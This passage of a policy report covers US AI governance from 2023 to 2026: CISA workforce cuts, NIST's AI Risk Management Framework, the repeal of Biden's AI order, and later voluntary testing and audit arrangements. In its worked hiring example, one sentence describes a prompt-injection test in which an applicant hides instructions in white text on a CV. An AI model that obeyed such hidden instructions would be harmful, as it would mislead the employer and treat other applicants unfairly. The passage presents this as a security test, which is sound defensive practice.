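CISA had about 3,300 employees in January 2025. In June 2026, MeriTalk reported that the latest total was 2,389, a fall of 28 percent. Most early departures were voluntary buyouts, according to Government Executive (2025), although CISA also closed offices that worked on election integrity and diversity. The work of industry partnership groups was on hold by June 2025, according to Federal News Network's *CISA at a crossroads amid workforce cuts, paused partnerships* (2025). The roadmap had relied on such groups for advice about AI.

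In November 2025, Geller reported on the effects inside the agency, citing a memo to staff that Cybersecurity Dive had obtained. The acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, wrote in it that CISA was "hampered by an approximately 40% vacancy rate across key mission areas". He wanted to hire more people by the end of September 2026. At a House hearing, however, he defended the layoffs and told lawmakers "we have the staff that we need", Cybersecurity Dive reported. He had some reason to stress the shortages in a memo about hiring, but the memo is the better evidence because he gave a specific figure to employees who could see the vacancies for themselves.

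The cuts also affected CISA's work on AI. Its chief AI officer left in 2025, and a year later it still hadn't replaced her, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*. CISA didn't get early access to Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities, though other agencies did. An unnamed industry source told Axios that companies now found it harder to know whom to share threat intelligence with, which was the problem the playbook was meant to solve. Even before the cuts, some experts had doubted that CISA protected critical infrastructure effectively.

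In 2026, the administration's budget proposed cutting hundreds more jobs at CISA, but in June Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told lawmakers that the agency needed about 600 more people. Government Executive (2026) reported that CISA planned to fill 329 "mission-critical" roles first. Trump also signed an executive order in June that gave CISA new work on AI.

Later in the year the new acting director, Nick Andersen, said hundreds of recruits had tentative offers and were waiting for a start date, according to Cybersecurity Dive. If CISA added 600 people to its last reported total and lost nobody, it would have about 2,990 employees, roughly 300 fewer than in January 2025.

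## NIST's AI guidance and the dispute over repealing the order

NIST published its main AI guidance, the AI Risk Management Framework, in January 2023, nine months before Biden signed his order, because Congress had called for such a framework in a 2020 law. A president could therefore revoke the order without changing the framework.

### The risk management framework

Companies are free to ignore NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). It defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how much harm it would do. It lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system: valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; protective of privacy; and fair, "with harmful bias managed". It then divides the work of managing risk into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. For example,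 a supermarket chain could use these functions when it buys an AI system to rank job applicants.

The chain governs by setting up the people and rules it needs before anything goes wrong. It adds the system to its AI inventory, makes an executive responsible for the risks and trains the recruiters who will use the system. It also plans what to do if the supplier's product fails and how to retire the system.

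To map the risks, the chain works out what the system is for and whom it could harm. It might find that the supplier trained the system on the CVs of office workers, although the chain mostly hires cashiers and warehouse staff. It estimates the likelihood and size of each possible harm, then decides whether to go ahead.

To measure, the chain tests the system before using it and regularly afterwards, preferably with help from people who didn't build it. Suppose it runs 1,000 old applications through the system, half from people under 40 and half from older people, and experienced recruiters had judged the two groups equally suitable. The system recommends 150 of the younger applicants (30 percent) and 90 of the older ones (18 percent). It may be penalising something linked to age, such as a graduation date. The chain should also test security, for example by checking whether an applicant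 can reach the top of the list by hiding instructions to the AI in white text on a CV.

In the "manage" step, the chain acts on the results. NIST's options are to reduce, transfer, avoid or accept a risk. The chain could remove graduation dates and test again, have a recruiter review every rejection, or abandon the system. It should also be able to switch the system off, and should tell affected people about errors.

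NIST leaves the chain to decide how large a gap between age groups is acceptable. Each organisation sets its own tolerance for risk, within the law, so two companies could get identical test results and make opposite decisions. This flexibility lets a hospital and a supermarket use the same document, but it also means that following the framework proves little about how safe a product is. NIST acknowledged in 2023 that experts had not agreed on reliable ways to measure AI risks, and it left future studies to determine whether the framework works.

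### What the order added

Biden's order required NIST to supplement the framework with a document on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. NIST released it on 26 July 2024 as one of four documents written under the order, three final and one a draft, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

The companion, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), covers 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. They include help with making weapons, easier hacking, leaks of personal data, harmful bias, and "confabulation", in which a model confidently produces false statements. A chatbot summarising CVs for the supermarket's recruiters, for example, might invent a qualification. NIST listed only risks for which it already had evidence. It cited recent research in which language models gave users little help with biological weapons beyond what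 a search engine could find, and it recommended continued monitoring.

Another of the July documents extended NIST's existing advice on secure software to AI models, including advice on protecting weights and checking training data for tampering. The draft among them dealt with deliberate misuse. It advised developers of dual-use foundation models to predict how people might misuse a model, plan for those risks, protect the weights from theft and measure how much the model would help an attacker. It also advised them to delay a release until their safeguards were adequate, watch for misuse afterwards and publish information about what they found.

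The draft came from the AI Safety Institute, which NIST had set up to continue the work the order began. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. Government testers could then look for dangerous abilities themselves, whereas the reporting requirement gave officials only the developers' own results. But the agreements were voluntary, and the institute had no legal power to stop a release.

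### Geller's article and the Republican pledge

In a WIRED article, Geller considered what would happen to these policies if Trump won. According to Digi.no's summary, he argued that Trump's opposition to "woke" safety standards for AI would probably mean removing the regulations that protect Americans from misinformation, discrimination and other harms. The one-line description of the article on Vulners is similar, but its only example is discrimination.

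Both accounts use the word "regulations" loosely. NIST's advice on bias and misinformation was voluntary, and the order's main binding duty on AI developers, the reporting requirement, concerned security. But some protections against discrimination did have legal force. Defense One (2024) reported that by July 2024 the order had led to a final rule on how nondiscrimination requirements in health programmes apply to AI, and to guidance on federal agencies' own use of AI in areas such as government benefits. A president can quickly withdraw guidance to agencies, but an agency normally has to complete a new rulemaking to cancel a final rule.

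At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, Trump said he would cancel the order and ban the use of AI to censor Americans' speech "on Day One", according to The Washington Times (2024). The Republican Party (2024) included the repeal in a two-sentence passage of the platform it adopted on 8 July 2024. Republicans called the order "dangerous" and said it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". In its place they promised AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". They didn't say which parts of the order they objected to, or whether they would keep any of its security measures.

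Trump had called AI "maybe the most dangerous thing", according to Scientific American's *How the Next President Will Determine the Future of AI*. He and his opponent, Kamala Harris, both wanted America to lead the world in AI, but they differed over what the government should do about the risks.

### The case for repeal

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that the White House should not have tried to make AI law "by executive decree". Congress had never voted to have the Commerce Department oversee AI models. Biden instead used the Defense Production Act to demand information about products that were mostly for civilians. Stretching an old law this way sets a precedent for a later president, perhaps one less interested in safety, to stretch it further.

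The legal objection is weaker because the order used the law only to collect information. But Thierer was right that governing by decree is weak in practice, since the reporting requirement ended with Biden's presidency.

Critics also worried about the burden on developers. JD Vance, Trump's running mate, argued that AI regulation would make it "actually harder for new entrants" to innovate, according to Improve the News, a site that collects politicians' statements. This argument was weak against the reporting requirement, which would have reached only a few well-resourced companies, but it applies better to NIST's guidance. The generative AI profile contains 35 pages of suggested actions, and if customers or courts came to treat them as the standard of care, a start-up with ten employees would struggle more than Google to follow them.

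The most political objection was to NIST's treatment of bias and disinformation. NIST's profile puts "information integrity", which covers disinformation campaigns, on the same list as help with nuclear and biological weapons. People broadly agree that a chatbot should not help a terrorist make a pathogen, but they disagree about which political claims are false. A developer that wants to please the government might train its model to avoid opinions that officials dislike, even if nobody orders it to. Critics could also point to guidance that has little to do with testing a product, such as NIST's request in the 2023 framework that organisations prioritise "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility" when they manage AI risks.

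The objection is less convincing when applied to all of NIST's work on bias. NIST counts statistical errors from unrepresentative data as bias, and says they can occur without prejudice. A hiring tool that wrongly rejects good older applicants is a bad product whatever the buyer's politics. Deciding when a difference between groups counts as harm is harder, and NIST conceded in the profile that people may reasonably disagree about the right baseline. It therefore used examples in which AI left someone worse off than without it.

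### The case for keeping the order

Nelson and Fields-Meyer (2024) defended the order in *The AI Dangers of a Second Trump Presidency*, published two weeks after Republicans adopted their platform. Both had advised the Biden White House on technology, and Fields-Meyer had worked on parts of the order, so they were defending their own record. They argued that Congress had failed to lead and that Biden had sensibly told agencies to apply their existing powers to AI. Those powers could address present harms, such as tenant screening software that discriminates against qualified renters, and possible future ones, such as AI tools for engineering dangerous biological materials. They said repeal would leave the companies that profit from AI to judge its safety.

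Opponents of repeal overstated what Americans would lose when they warned that victims of fraud, deepfake nudes and wrongly denied benefits would be on their own. The order gave victims no new right to sue, and existing laws against fraud and discrimination didn't depend on it. Repeal could remove the president's instruction to agencies to apply those laws to AI, which matters if agencies would otherwise neglect the problem.

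Defenders of the order had a better argument, which was that the government needs early warning. Before a release, often only the developer knows what a new model can do. If a model is unusually good at finding software flaws, officials who hear about it early can help banks and hospitals fix their systems before criminals get access. Without a duty to report, the government depends on companies to volunteer bad news about products they want to sell. In 2024 this argument rested mostly on predictions, as NIST's cautious findings on biological weapons show, but a warning system has to be in place before the danger arises to be useful.

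The case for NIST's guidance is simpler because it was voluntary and gave companies with no AI specialists a free method for finding problems. Repealing it would therefore save little money and could leave small companies with less help. In an Ipsos poll cited by The New York Review of Books, 83 percent of Americans did not trust AI companies to develop the technology responsibly. This suggests that the public wanted some outside check, but not necessarily this order or the use of a wartime law to enforce it.

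### What happened after the election

Trump revoked the order within hours of taking office, as Geller had anticipated, and signed a replacement three days later. The new order called for AI free from ideological bias and for a review of policies made under the old one. Eric Gastfriend of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation told Fortune (2025) that agencies had stopped work on Biden's AI policies by the time Trump signed the new order. Gastfriend called it a "placeholder" until the administration had a full strategy.

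In that strategy, the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the 2023 framework. The instruction confirmed the most specific part of Geller's forecast. NIST still publishes the original text online, with a notice that a revision is in progress.

The AI Safety Institute survived because NIST had set it up and could keep it without Biden's order. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He kept its voluntary agreements with developers and its tests for dangers such as hacking and biological weapons, and told it to assess foreign AI systems and resist what he saw as unnecessary foreign regulation of American technology. In slides from March, NIST (2026) listed further tasks from the Action Plan, including security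 standards for AI data centres and tests of whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points. NIST was also to consider turning its programme for evaluating deepfake detection into a formal guideline, so some work on deceptive content continued under the heading of forensic evidence.

NIST's technical work on AI security expanded. Between December 2025 and January 2026 it took comments on a draft that applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI, according to Digital Policy Alert. In July 2026 it announced a platform that grades AI models in selected areas using exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Because developers haven't seen the data, they can't train their models on the answers. In November NIST (2026) published a draft guide to attacks on AI agents and ways to limit the damage. The draft used Trump's preferred name for AI, "Super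 Intelligence", but its subject would have fitted easily into the Biden programme.

Geller's forecast was therefore right about the repeal and about the work on misinformation and bias, but security testing largely survived. His headline's larger claim, that a Trump win could unleash dangerous AI, is harder to judge. Much more capable models came out after the repeal, but Biden's order never gave the government the power to delay a model's release. The clearest loss was the requirement that developers share information with the government.

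Axios also made a forecast just after the election that has proved accurate. It predicted that deregulation would replace talk of AI safety, but warned that Trump often changed his mind and that his policies could shift quickly.

### The return to early access and audits

Federal AI policy shifted in June 2026, when Trump signed his order on voluntary early access to advanced models. The aim is to test the models for security risks, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Companies can give the government access up to 30 days before release. The Treasury Department also had to set up a clearinghouse with industry to find and fix software flaws, according to Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026).

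This partly vindicated the people who had defended Biden's order. The administration that ended mandatory reporting had concluded that it needed to know about dangerous abilities before the public got access to them, but it didn't accept the defenders' view that the law should compel companies to cooperate.

The AI Now Institute, a research group that often criticises the technology industry, objected that the White House would show the rules for these reviews only to participating companies. Secrecy can be justified for a test that reveals how to attack a power grid, but it also keeps outsiders from judging whether the reviews are strict. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, doubted that, after the cuts at CISA and a purge of the National Security Agency's leadership, the government had enough experts to carry out the order.

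On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies signed an accord on AI safety. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of it as "nonbinding". It relies on the companies to check themselves, with help from auditors they hire:

| | Participation | Who tests or checks the model | Timing |
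|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's reporting requirement, 2023 | Compulsory | The developer, which reports its results | Ongoing |
| AI Safety Institute agreements, 2024 | Voluntary | Government testers | Before and after release |
| Trump's order, June 2026 | Voluntary | Government testers | Up to 30 days before release |
| Accord with six companies, September 2026 | Voluntary | An internal team and an outside auditor | Both in place by 31 December 2026 |

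Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", an AI task force, on 4 October. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead it, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, and one of its aims is to prevent "overregulation", according to *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

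The day after the announcement, Geller reported that the task force would coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, civil society groups and critical infrastructure operators. The plans didn't mention CISA, which normally works with those operators. In June its acting director, Nick Andersen, had told an audience that they could search for the agency's name and "see us all over that executive order". In November, experts told Geller (2026), for *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that without CISA the task force could have trouble working with infrastructure operators. CISA may still have a role in private, despite its absence from public discussions.

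The deadline for hiring auditors came out of a 3 December meeting between the task force and the six companies, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, so they will choose their auditors before settling the standards for the controls those auditors are supposed to check. A company that selects and pays its own auditor also has a reason to prefer a lenient one, and because the accord is voluntary, the government cannot force it to choose another.
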